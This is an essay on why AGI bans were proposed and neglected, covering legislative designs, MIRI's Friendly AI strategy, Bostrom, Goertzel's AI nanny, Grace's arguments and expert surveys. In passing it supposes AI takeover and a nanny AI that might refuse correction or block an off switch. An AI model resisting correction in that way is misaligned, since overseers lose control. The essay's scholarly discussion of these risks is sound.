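Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had worked with de Garis, and Joel Pitt doubted that legislators could define what they were forbidding. In 2012 they argued that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to set criteria had failed. They also expected AGI to bring obvious economic benefits in many industries, so they thought governments were unlikely to restrict it over speculative long-term risks. They preferred to develop AGI openly and try to make it friendly.

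Laws often use vague terms, such as "negligence" or "reasonable care", and courts work out the details case by case. This is possible because courts hear many cases and one wrong decision does limited harm, but they might not get a second case under a law against AGI. Vagueness is also a bigger problem when the law covers research rather than finished machines, because researchers may not know what they are making.

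In 2017, for example, researchers at Google published a new design for neural networks, the transformer, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A board that followed Yampolskiy and Fox would very probably have called this narrow AI, like spellchecking. Within a few years, companies had used transformers to build systems that write programs, answer medical questions and hold conversations. Goertzel and Pitt were right that the line is hard to draw in advance. A board could have reconsidered once transformers proved so versatile, but by then the design was public.

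Goertzel and Pitt thought governments would act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for space flight. They feared that this would be too late, because researchers might then reach full human-level AGI before diplomats could negotiate a treaty. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the closest thing to such a moment. Politicians began to discuss the danger much more seriously, but four years later there was still no treaty restricting AGI.

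Their forecast gives a reason to set up legal institutions before the shock comes. Wilson's treaty could have done this even if it restricted no AI research at first, because the experts, inspectors and courts would already have been in place. But a government that sees no immediate danger has little reason to pay for inspectors.

### What legislatures did

No legislature adopted any of these designs. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future because most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. They also noted that laws tend to lag behind technology, and that rules for particular uses of AI would probably not extend to basic research.

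Parts of Posner's idea did reach the US government. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed guidance to help federal agencies weigh catastrophic risks when making policy, and an executive order requiring them to report on such risks. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats of global catastrophe. Unlike Posner's proposed board, the department cannot forbid a research project under this law.

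Review boards for AI were still left mostly to institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) cites many earlier calls for such boards, including one by Yampolskiy and Fox. It recommends a committee modeled on laboratory biosafety committees, with some features of the committees that protect human subjects and animals.

Wilson's treaty had even less effect. Eleven years later, Llerena (2024) described his own article as "among the first" to propose aims for a global system focused on AGI and other high-risk AI. This is not strictly wrong, because Wilson had covered three technologies, but it suggests that others had not built on his plan. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that existing regulation still deals with separate problems such as privacy and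 consumer safety, not the threat to human existence.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to dealing with the problem of definition. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can count operations without settling what AGI is. But the duties are mainly to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Posner, Wilson, and Yampolskiy and Fox had all wanted to intervene during research, before there was a finished machine to test.

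## Why those most worried about AI did not ask for a ban

Some of the people who most feared superintelligence between 2000 and 2014 did not try to ban it. They worked at or near the Singularity Institute, a small American charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. They wanted careful researchers to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. They expected a ban to fail, and several also badly wanted the benefits a safe superintelligence could bring.

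### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, co-founded the institute in 2000, at first to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. He soon decided that such a machine would be kind to people only if its designers made it so. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he described the design features and mental architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need, and analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's. He called an AI Friendly if it could make real-world plans and took "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions".

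In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues), the institute listed its activities as research, education and conferences; lobbying was not among them. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute when he wrote *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on strategy. The options he planned to examine included forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an AGI.

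### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky explained his objection to a ban in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if one person or a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments, and can work despite a few exceptions. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a particular task.

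Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually requires unanimity, which he called impossible, and that slowing one down requires a majority. He granted that mass movements sometimes succeed after decades of work, but warned that historians mostly write about the successful ones. He thought a small group could speed up a technology it liked, and that raising 100 million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change, so he preferred to fund Friendly AI.

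His choice also depended on what the first powerful AI could do. If it could cause only limited damage, he thought, ordinary laws might be enough. Legislators could make researchers publish their safety methods or penalise those whose machines did harm, and a majority of Friendly AIs could hold off the rest. But he expected a sharp jump in intelligence. The first AI past some threshold might then wipe out humanity or, if it was Friendly, prevent anyone from creating a hostile one. Researchers would need to build a Friendly AI only once, but they would have to get it right on the first try and before anyone less careful built a powerful AI.

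Yudkowsky's plan includes a prohibition. He had no objection to stopping dangerous AI everywhere, but he didn't think people could do it and hoped a Friendly AI would.

Yudkowsky compared a world that keeps building AIs to a dealer working through a pack of cards, who will eventually deal the ace of clubs. A ban would also eventually fail if each year brought some chance that somebody broke it, but how long it lasted would depend on that chance. At 10 percent a year, the ban has an even chance of lasting six or seven years, and at 2 percent, 34 years. Those years would have been especially useful to Yudkowsky, who wrote that laying firm foundations for Friendly AI takes years and that the work must be finished before AGI arrives. An imperfect ban could therefore have helped his own plan. His best answer is that winning a ban might take decades too, and that people who spend their lives campaigning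 for one are not working on the mathematics.

Yudkowsky also considered controls on supercomputers but would not have relied on them, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He wrote that the raw materials for AI were already in people's wristwatches and dishwashers, and that only a lack of knowledge separated humanity from the danger. He asked readers to imagine that lumps of enriched uranium had powered cars and ships all over the world before anyone thought of the chain reaction.

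Yet he regarded faster computers as harmful, because they make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and do not help make it Friendly. In his joking version of Moore's law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He would not argue for restrictions, because he doubted the benefit and expected AI researchers to fight them "tooth and nail". He also would not have put much effort into opposing restrictions, since he did not think Friendly AI would need the biggest computers.

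AI has since developed much as Yudkowsky feared. In the chapter, he complained that neural networks are opaque, and he feared a buildup of powerful, public techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. Today's leading systems are neural networks that their makers only partly understand. They also cost far more than Yudkowsky's 100 million dollars, so his local strategy, in which a small group of careful theorists builds the first superintelligence, has little prospect of success. The same expense makes a ban easier to enforce, because a computer the size of a wristwatch is no longer much use for building a leading system.

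Yudkowsky was slow to change his mind. In October 2013 he met three people who doubted the institute's plans, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky began by saying that civilization "doesn't seem to be handling" the problem, so it was up to the institute to handle it. A few years later the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do as King of the World. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (Horgan), he answered that he would put well-paid researchers on an island, where they could study AGI without publishing anything dangerous. He thought that even a king could not pass a reasonable law that would delay AI for very long when computers were everywhere.

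### Bostrom on delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was more interested in timing. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he proposed differential technological development, which meant trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Like Yudkowsky, he doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could prevent every violation. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, he wrote, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. He made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large factories. The most capable AI now fits that exception because it depends on chips that very few factories can make.

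Sotala and Yampolskiy object to Bostrom's policy that people often don't know which technologies to slow. Better computer networks, for example, might give a dangerous AGI more machines to take over, or might be harder to break into. They also cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who think researchers should develop AGI early, while hardware is still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. If researchers stopped work on AGI while chipmakers carried on, whoever eventually wrote the software could run it at once on thousands or millions of cheap machines. This is a decent argument against banning AI research alone, but not against a halt that also covers chips.

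In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom argued that if people could one day settle the stars around them, every second of delay forfeits trillions of lives that people might have lived. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 10 million years is 1 percent of it.

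Bostrom recognised that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people already alive. About 55 million of the world's 6.3 billion people died in 2003, or roughly 0.9 percent. If a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by about 9 points. Halving a 20 percent risk through ten years of safety research would therefore just justify the delay, but halving a 5 percent risk would not. So people who agreed about the danger could reasonably disagree about a moratorium, depending on how much they cared about future generations.

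In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom stated a "technological completion conjecture": as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This seems to count against any permanent ban, but Bostrom did not accept the common argument that it makes blocking research futile. He argued that even if superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, when it arrives, and which other technologies arrive first, may still determine whether people survive it. His reasoning supports an enforceable moratorium rather well, but he didn't campaign for one.

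### Goertzel's AI nanny

Goertzel had doubted that legislators could define AGI or that human regulators could keep up with it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he proposed building a limited AGI that would watch over the world and hold back superintelligence while people worked out what kind they wanted. He developed the idea in an academic article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), which also allowed for a nanny that would hold back superintelligence permanently.

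The nanny would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control a huge number of robots. Its makers would program it to prevent any technology that threatened its work. They would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

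He argued that nobody has a practical way to halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that people will become less able to watch them all. He thought Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would probably need a nanny to enforce it. He wrote that he disliked bosses and bureaucracies and that part of him rebelled against the idea of a nanny, but he accepted it for the same reason he accepted government.

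Goertzel called the nanny "mildly superhuman", but he imagined it as far above people as people are above apes. A machine that far ahead in general intelligence would be a superintelligence by most definitions, including Bostrom's, so his plan would require building a superintelligence to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

A nanny AI's makers would face most of the dangers they hoped to postpone. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. When someone put a similar objection to Goertzel, he found it wholly implausible. He thought it was far harder to keep an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself into something vastly more intelligent, and a nanny would never redesign itself that way.

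Goertzel was right that this removes one hard problem, but the nanny's makers would still have to specify its goals correctly. Its orders to prevent any technology that threatened its work could give it a reason to stop people from building an off switch. The rule about majorities might restrain it, but only if it judged correctly what people would think if they knew everything. Goertzel admitted that its makers might specify the goals badly and that it might then refuse to be corrected. He wanted to program it to listen to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood, but conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He asked whether the alternatives were any safer.

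Putting an AI nanny in charge would take either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or, as Goertzel said openly, one party installing it without anyone else's permission. Governments that trusted each other enough to let a machine run the world could probably agree on inspectors and a treaty. Goertzel would reply that human inspectors could not keep up for long. That may be true of engineered viruses, but an AI project that needs a vast data centre is easier to watch.

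The 200-year limit is strange for a moratorium, because the nanny would have to give way to a greater intelligence by that date whether or not anyone had learned to make one safe. When asked what would happen next, Goertzel said he had no idea, and that this was the whole point. He wanted to make many copies of himself, some of which would stay much as he was, while others would ascend to "godhood" by merging with powerful AI minds.

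### The survey's verdict on relinquishment

In 2013 the institute published the first comprehensive survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. It ran to 82 pages with more than 250 references, and Sotala wrote the great majority of it. Muehlhauser, the head of the institute, was the third author of an earlier draft, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, 2012). Sotala told readers that the draft's comments came from "an SI-ish point of view", meaning the Singularity Institute's. The 2015 article by Sotala and Yampolskiy is a revised version of the survey.

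*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* sorted the proposals into actions by society, outside constraints on an AGI, and safe internal design. Relinquishment came under actions by society, and included both outlawing AGI and restricting hardware. Besides Joy, McKibben and Berglas, the paper cited Weng and colleagues, who had considered a ban because they thought AGI would force society to replace human-centred values with a mixture of human and robot values. They thought a ban could be permanent or last until somebody found a way to settle the conflict.

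Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not "a viable class of proposals". They thought it had the same problems as regulation, but worse. No society had ever permanently given up a general technology like AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. They still supported regulation in general, because international rules had worked for many technologies and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know which form of regulation would work best.

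Regulation and bans overlap more than these verdicts suggest. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted as regulation both review boards that could ban a project completely and Wilson's treaty, whose experts could order a worldwide prohibition until further research was done. They would therefore support a ban on AGI if a panel of experts imposed it temporarily, but call it unworkable if a legislature passed it outright. They also wrote that regulation might end in catastrophe if even one country refused to cooperate, so the need for worldwide cooperation doesn't distinguish a ban from regulation.

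### Does "no precedent" mean "not viable"?

The historical claim is probably true, but it is weak evidence that a ban would fail. Steam engines, electricity and computers were as widely useful as the technologies Sotala and Yampolskiy had in mind, and no group of governments ever seriously tried to ban any of them worldwide, let alone because it might kill everyone. With so few attempts, history can't show that such bans fail. It does suggest that people rarely want to give up something so useful, which is a reason to be pessimistic about winning political support for a ban, rather than about enforcing one.

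Sotala and Yampolskiy held the lack of a precedent against a ban, but nobody had ever built a safe superintelligence either. They still thought the most promising long-term proposals were an AGI that learns human values and an AGI with a mind built like a person's. They were right not to dismiss these for lack of a precedent, and they should have treated a ban the same way.

They also set too strict a test by looking for a technology that people had given up "for good". A ban that eventually failed could still delay the technology, as Japan's long restraint over guns did, so their conclusion hardly applies to a moratorium.

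Only their argument about incentives still holds. Many companies and armies would be tempted to cheat on a ban, so any proposal for one has to explain why they would hold back.

### Katja Grace on the neglect of slowing AI

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, tried to explain this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She noticed that people who feared extinction from AI usually dismissed the idea of slowing it down, often without much thought. She collected their reasons over many months and argued against most of them.

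She answers the fear of losing a race with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build an AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose 10. Each player does best by doing what the other does. If the other player holds back, building loses 1 unit on average, so holding back is better. If the other player builds, holding back loses 10 units and building loses only 6 on average, so building is better.

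With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, never build if it is above 90 percent, and copy the other player in between. She said that the numbers were made up, and one of them plainly makes building look too attractive, since it makes extinction no worse than losing to a rival. Counting extinction as worse lowers the 45 percent limit, as it did for a government tempted to cheat on a treaty, but leaves the 90 percent limit unchanged.

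A player between those limits should want an agreement that both sides will keep, but should join the race if the other side is certain to build. This largely explains the institute's strategy. Yudkowsky thought the danger was extreme, but he was also sure that somebody would always build, so he wanted the careful people to build first. The game leaves out an important drawback of that strategy. A second competitor makes everyone hurry, which raises the chance of disaster.

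### Why they were so sure that somebody would build it

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both stated the belief in inevitability outright, so it is the best documented explanation for why a ban was neglected. Grace thought they had greatly overestimated the economic forces behind technology. She wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

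These cases show that valuable work can go undone for decades, even when nobody is trying very hard to stop it. They are less convincing as a guide to AI, because most people who die of strep A live in poor countries and could not have paid much for a vaccine, whereas companies that build AI already have rich customers.

Grace also suspected that people habitually treat any force as either nothing or unlimited. If they cannot stop AI forever, they assume that they cannot delay it at all, and if a regulation would miss one dangerous project, they call it worthless. Yudkowsky's pack of cards can lead to this mistake. His argument that one defector could be fatal is a reason to expect a ban to fail eventually, but he treated it as a reason not to try one.

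*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mostly disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. The same seems true of disputes about bans. Yudkowsky and McKibben had much the same information about computers in 2003, and the main difference was that McKibben believed societies could refuse a technology.

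### Hopes, friends and small numbers

Hope for AI's benefits also mattered. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing may die waiting for a moratorium to end, and Grace thought this tempted people to gamble on getting safe AI soon. Goertzel had such hopes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that humanity's alternatives probably "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct", because no species can survive indefinitely if it keeps running risks. But he was thinking of a million years or more, and a thirty-year pause would hardly matter on that scale. The hope for benefits is a good explanation of why few of these people wanted a permanent ban, but it explains their lack of interest in a temporary one only if they were thinking of their own lifetimes.

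Others worried about making enemies. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to convince AI researchers that safety people were "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Some thought such a campaign would betray their friends in AI companies. Grace replied that those friends had no right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful was not a betrayal, although they might still retaliate. This worry probably did more to keep people quiet after about 2015, when many of them had friends or jobs in the leading companies. The Singularity Institute had fewer friends there to lose in 2008. But it needed AI researchers to listen, and Yudkowsky already expected them to fight any limit on their computers.

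There were also very few people to do the work. They could write papers on Friendly AI but could not inspect the world's laboratories, so a local strategy was the only kind they could carry out themselves. That doesn't explain why they did not ask others to act, since Berglas and Wilson each proposed worldwide restrictions with even less help. Grace complained that people kept asking what "we" should do, meaning the safety community or the United States, and forgot that somebody else might be better placed to act. She had found it easy to interest strangers in the danger, including her taxi drivers and a make-up artist. But neither Berglas nor Wilson succeeded, so the institute may have been right that asking for a ban before 2014 would have achieved nothing at the time.

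Grace's charge that the institute applied a double standard is harder to rebut. Its researchers knew that nobody had any idea how to build a Friendly superintelligence and took that as a reason to start work, yet they gave up on stopping the world from building a dangerous one because nobody had any idea how to do that either. A few of them could have spent those years working out how a ban might operate, without expecting quick success, just as they worked on the mathematics of safe AI.

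By 2022 Yudkowsky thought the technical work was failing, but he still did not think a ban would save anyone. In a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. If the leading developer held back, he argued, five others would be able to destroy the world two years later. The only exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In March 2023, he publicly called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs.

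## What AI researchers and the public thought of the danger before 2014

Most AI researchers before 2014 did not share the fears of Yudkowsky and his colleagues. A panel of their main scientific society studied the danger in 2008 and 2009, and its conclusions were largely reassuring. Surveys found more worry, but mostly among people already interested in the subject. None of these surveys included a question about whether governments should ban superintelligence.

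### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, convened the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members were prominent researchers, including Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, and Andrew Ng, who later helped start Google's work on large neural networks. Nobody from the Singularity Institute took part.

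AAAI published the panel's terms of reference, which cited Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity and films about machines that escape control. Horvitz wanted scientists to examine these fears and respond to them. The panel was also to consider guidelines for research, and policies that "might constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. It could therefore discuss limits on research, although the policies it had in mind would restrict what machines do rather than prohibit building them.

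The members worked in three groups by email and telephone for several months. Nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. That July, six members and the chairs presented highlights in a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

In August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the panel's findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a study of its possible forms, to learn how likely and dangerous each was. The group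 that had considered these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

Oddly, Horvitz and Selman recommended a campaign of reassurance before doing the research that would justify it. They wanted scientists to share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but gave hardly any themselves. The closest they came was to say that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect superintelligence later, but it is little evidence of what would happen once a machine could improve its own design.

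The panel was more specific about nearer problems. It discussed malicious software that might study people for a long time and then secretly act against them, machines that appear to care about their users, and who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

The interim report recommends no limits on research and records no discussion of any. It mentions a moratorium only to explain why AI did not need one. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975, during a halt to some of their experiments, because they had just learned to modify genetic material and had to decide quickly what was safe. Horvitz and Selman saw no such urgency in AI. They liked the association with socially responsible science, but they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

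The *New York Times* put the story on its front page under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", although the panel was mostly unworried. Lance Fortnow (2009), a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the members, wrote in *The Singularity* that the article read a bit like bad science fiction. One member, David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, was much less sceptical than the report suggests. He told Fortnow that computers might out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, which they now do. After that he expected a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself.

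### Replies and second thoughts

Bill Hibbard, who had been calling for regulation since 2005, objected to the reassurance. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) agreed with the panel that people might well keep control of the machines, but he feared what the owners would do with them, such as supporting dictators with robot armies. He asked for regulations, treaties and help for the unemployed.

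A final report had still not appeared in 2012, when a book of essays reprinted the interim one as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He asked how anyone could keep the technology from hostile groups and enforce rules about it. Although Vinge had predicted the end of the human era, his reply was relaxed. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and expected more and more people to join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

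About five years after the panel met, its co-chair, Selman, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear, whereas even Thrun's prize-winning car had driven around "blind".

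Selman still thought a ban would be harder to agree on than the biologists' rules, because the biologists' experiments had posed an immediate risk to researchers and the public, and laboratories could contain them physically. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but not the techniques behind them, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars also need autonomous control. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that watches the main one. His objection is a good one against banning particular techniques, but it is weaker against limiting how large or capable a system may be, since uses such as self-driving cars do not require superintelligence.

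In 2014, Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long study of AI's effects. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included the loss of control among 18 suggested topics. He thought researchers should address people's anxieties even if these were unwarranted, either by showing that the feared outcome could not happen or by working out how to prevent it. But he also saw a halt to research as a danger. He asked whether anxiety might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research", and wrote that delays in bringing AI into medicine were already causing unnecessary deaths.

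### Surveys of researchers

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. AI Impacts gives the respondents' median forecast for human-level machines as fifty years, or 2022.

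The audience at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary was more doubtful. The organisers asked when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". Anyone who gave either answer would probably have thought a ban premature or pointless.

In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed people with far higher expectations. Twenty-one participants at a conference on AGI in March 2009 answered on paper and not anonymously; the response rate is unknown. One question concerned the Turing test, which a machine passes if it converses well enough to seem human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that a machine would pass by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

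The survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first machine to pass came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Answers varied widely. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary, that four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60 percent whoever built the machine. All but four of the 21 were AI researchers, so some may have been working towards a machine they expected to harm humanity.

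Most of these researchers thought that even 100 billion dollars a year would not bring AGI much closer, and several thought so much money would slow the work down. They expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated theorists. If they had been right, withholding money would not have delayed AGI much, and inspectors would have had to look for a handful of people with good ideas. But progress has depended heavily on expensive hardware.

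Müller and Bostrom ran the largest survey of experts in the period, in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 percent) replied. To avoid loaded terms, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine existing. They also assigned probabilities, totaling 100 percent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

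| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Average probability of a bad outcome | Of which "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
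| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The median respondent also gave a 75 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level, and a 10 percent chance within two years. The most-cited authors gave lower chances, 50 percent and 5 percent.

The overall figure of 31 percent for a bad outcome exaggerates how worried the field was. More than two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together gave a bad outcome an average of about 20 percent, including about 7 percent for a catastrophe. A few high answers can also raise these averages a lot. If three of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 80 percent and the other 26 had answered zero, the average would have been 8 percent. Müller and Bostrom also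 describe the result as a forecast about superintelligence, but the question mentioned only a human-level machine.

People who thought the subject foolish may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that those who hadn't replied expected later dates, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three answers were too few to be sure.

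Even a perfect sample would not have shown how many researchers wanted a ban. Two researchers who both put the chance of a bad outcome at 20 percent would have given the same survey answer, even if one thought governments could enforce a ban and supported it, while the other expected it to fail, as Yudkowsky did, and preferred to fund safety research. Respondents also estimated dates on the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so they did not have to consider whether governments might stop the work. Müller and Bostrom concluded only that people should study the effects of superintelligence before it was too late.

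### Arguments that no action was needed

Many sceptics thought AGI was too far away to matter. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and should not be wasted on unlikely futures. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared the risk to that of asteroids. If an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits every 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is only about 0.1 percent, yet most people think the danger worth studying. They considered AGI within a century much more likely than that. They added that nobody knew how long it would take to learn to make AGI safe, so waiting until AGI was close might leave too little time.

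The comparison with watching for asteroids is a sufficient answer to anyone who opposed all study of the danger, but it is a much weaker argument for a ban. Watching for asteroids is cheap and requires nobody to give anything up, whereas a ban would take much political effort and might deprive people of useful machines. Nordmann's point about scarce attention is therefore stronger against a campaign for a ban than against a few researchers writing papers.

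Others doubted that machines would have any motive to harm people. Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI, pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority, and thought computers would assist people rather than replace them. He and a co-author also saw no particular reason for AGIs to act against humanity. Berglas and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro both gave the standard reply, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources. As for authority, Hibbard observed that people differ very little in intelligence compared with how much machines will be able to differ. The human record is therefore weak evidence about a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees.

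The physicist David Deutsch denied that superintelligence was possible. He argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up the experiments people need to test their theories. One of Fortnow's readers similarly argued that if machine A can design machine B, A can also simulate B step by step, so B can do nothing that A cannot. The same reader noted that this argument fails when time matters, because a computer may take seconds to do a task that takes a person more than a hundred years.

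In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers illustrated how much speed alone could matter. He imagined his laboratory switching on a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaving it until noon on Monday. If it thought a million times as fast as a person, it would have the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to decide what to do next. Kuipers wrote that such possibilities frightened him on some days, but he did not worry much overall because he expected the machine to go insane from boredom. It is hard to see, however, why engineers would build a machine that could be bored.

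The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that there are no good examples of programs that anyone could improve indefinitely. His objection counts against an endless intelligence explosion, but a machine would only need to improve enough to surpass people. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, thought that a single computer would always lose to the combined intelligence of a society. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, agreed that an AGI would do better to trade than to work alone, but pointed out that a community of AGIs could trade with one another and leave humans behind.

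### What the public thought

The best evidence on public opinion is a survey about robots. Interviewers questioned 26,751 people in the 27 countries of the European Union between 25 February and 12 March 2012 (European Commission, *Eurobarometer 77.1*, 2013). Seventy percent had a positive view of robots, as did 88 percent of those who had some experience of them (European Commission, 2012). Many worried about jobs (Robohub, *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012*, 2012).

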